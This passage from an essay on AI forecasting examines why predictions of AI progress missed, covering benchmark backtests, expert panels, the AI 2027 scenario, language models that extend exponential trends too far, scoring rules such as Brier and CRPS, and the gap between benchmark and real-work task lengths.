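The forecast for the best agent was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for the simple agent was about 20 points too low. A break is a good explanation for the second error. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted almost all their predictions to models from before reasoning training, and warned that reasoning models might improve faster. When they wrote, replacing a simple agent with a carefully designed one raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62%. With Opus 4.5, the gap between the two kinds of agent was only about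 7 points, though the simple agents in the two comparisons were not identical. Developers had probably trained into the model much of what agent designers used to add.

The first error can occur without a break. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could rise to 100%. If some problems have faulty tests that reject correct answers, the real ceiling is lower, and forecasts near that ceiling will be too high.

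Their backtest could not have revealed either problem. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts looked 11 months ahead and covered different kinds of tasks. They acknowledged that they lacked evidence about longer periods, and some of their intervals were very wide. The 95% interval for the date when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

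### Expert panels and AI 2027

Panels of forecasters have made the opposite error to the one in the 87% forecast. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results in July 2025.

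Reasoning training explains much of that surprise, because it improved models' performance in mathematics so much, but it can't explain all of the panel's errors. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, superforecasters also gave only about a 7% chance to the score that models reached by 2025, and the experts gave about 25%. Much of the improvement on MMLU came with GPT-4 in March 2023, a year and a half before the first reasoning model.

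The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and later graded its predictions for that year. It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 75% that August. At 65% of the pace, events that the scenario places two years after its start would take about three years.

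The ECI kept rising at its post-2024 rate throughout 2025, so this error can be explained without a slowdown. The scenario was too steep because it projected further acceleration too soon, whereas the panel had underestimated how much the process could change.

### Language models that extrapolate too well

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that relying on a capable language model can make forecasts worse when fast growth is about to end.

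Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grow roughly exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The measure always came between day 70 and day 149, so a good forecast had to allow for a break that did not appear in the visible data. As a control, they used series that grew in a straight line and then had the same kind of drop.

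Each model gave five percentiles for every forecast, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' ECI scores and their accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that models with higher ECI scores always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

| Series | Language models | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
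| Epidemic growth, then a fall | 27 | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | 30 | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |

The drop alone did not make the more capable models less accurate. They recognised exponential growth more readily and extended it further, so their errors were larger when the growth stopped. Extending a linear trend too far produces much smaller errors. An appendix to the paper describes the correlation for the linear series as null, which contradicts the main text. It is therefore safer to conclude that the reversal disappears on linear series than that capability helps there.

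The more capable models were not more certain overall. In related tests on a strategy game and on measles, the 90th percentile of their forecasts rose with the growth, while the 10th percentile stayed roughly the same. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the hyperinflation, but then gave a median about seven million times too high.

Some scoring rules don't penalize such mistakes. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance that cases will fall to 100. The first puts the remaining 20% on 1,000 cases, and the second puts it on 100,000. Cases fall to 100. If the question is whether there will be more than 500 cases, both forecasters gave a probability of 20%. The *Brier score* is the squared error of that probability, so both get 0.04. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the squared error over every possible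 threshold. Lower is better for both scores. The CRPS is 0.04 × 900, or 36, for the first forecaster and 0.04 × 99,900, or 3,996, for the second.

Merrill and colleagues found this reversal on the strategy game, where more capable models did better by Brier score and worse by CRPS at long horizons, even when both scores came from the same forecasts. The choice of score may be why other tests are more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the leading agents matched the market consensus when they could search for information published before the question date. That benchmark scores probabilities with an index based on the Brier score, so it may not detect extreme errors in forecasts of quantities.

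Every series in the epidemic experiment eventually turned down, which penalises anyone who extends the growth. Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential series that keep growing, where the same habit should help. They also tested 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, without selecting the severe ones. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. But measles outbreaks always peak, so this too is evidence only about series in which growth reliably ends.

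A few very large misses can dominate a model's average CRPS because the score measures errors in cases rather than percentages. That is appropriate for a hospital that has to prepare beds, but a score based on logarithms might give a weaker result.

The choice of units may therefore matter for AI forecasts. METR's time horizon grows exponentially in minutes, so asking a language model to forecast the horizon's logarithm would make the task more like the linear control. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps. Reminding the models that a trend may not continue did not help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation data, and only partly helped on house prices.

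### Right about the index, wrong about its use

All these scores assume that the forecaster predicted the right quantity. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known AI forecasts predicted the wrong one, because success on benchmarks overstates what AI can do in real research work.

Naam's evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI and Google staff gave to AI systems in their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates by task length for January to July. Google released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI followed in November with a longer series and a revised method. Naam finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The extrapolated horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google.

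Part of the gap comes from whose time the measures count. METR's task lengths are based on the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist might work up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures are based on specialists who are ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to three- to fourfold. Naam attributes much of the rest to the choice of tasks, because benchmark designers need clear-cut problems that a computer can mark.

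A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take roughly 22 months if the index rises 14 points a year and each doubling corresponds to five points. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, though giving better models harder assignments could produce the same pattern, as the third section explained. How fast progress looks also depends on the reliability required. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which looks rapid to anyone who can tolerate frequent failures.

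Naam also says that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. That factor combines the scenario's own error with the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. *AI 2027* used a scale like METR's and warned that real work might differ. If the gap accounts for a factor of 33, as at OpenAI, the scenario's own error is a factor of about three, or between one and two doublings.

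The same problem can affect a forecast of which model will be best. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI. After using Astra, he wrote in *AI #197* that he found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. One user's preference is weak evidence about usefulness in general, but even an accurate ECI forecast could not have predicted that preference. A forecaster interested in useful work needs to predict success on a stated mix of real tasks at a stated reliability, and to score the forecast against records of that work.
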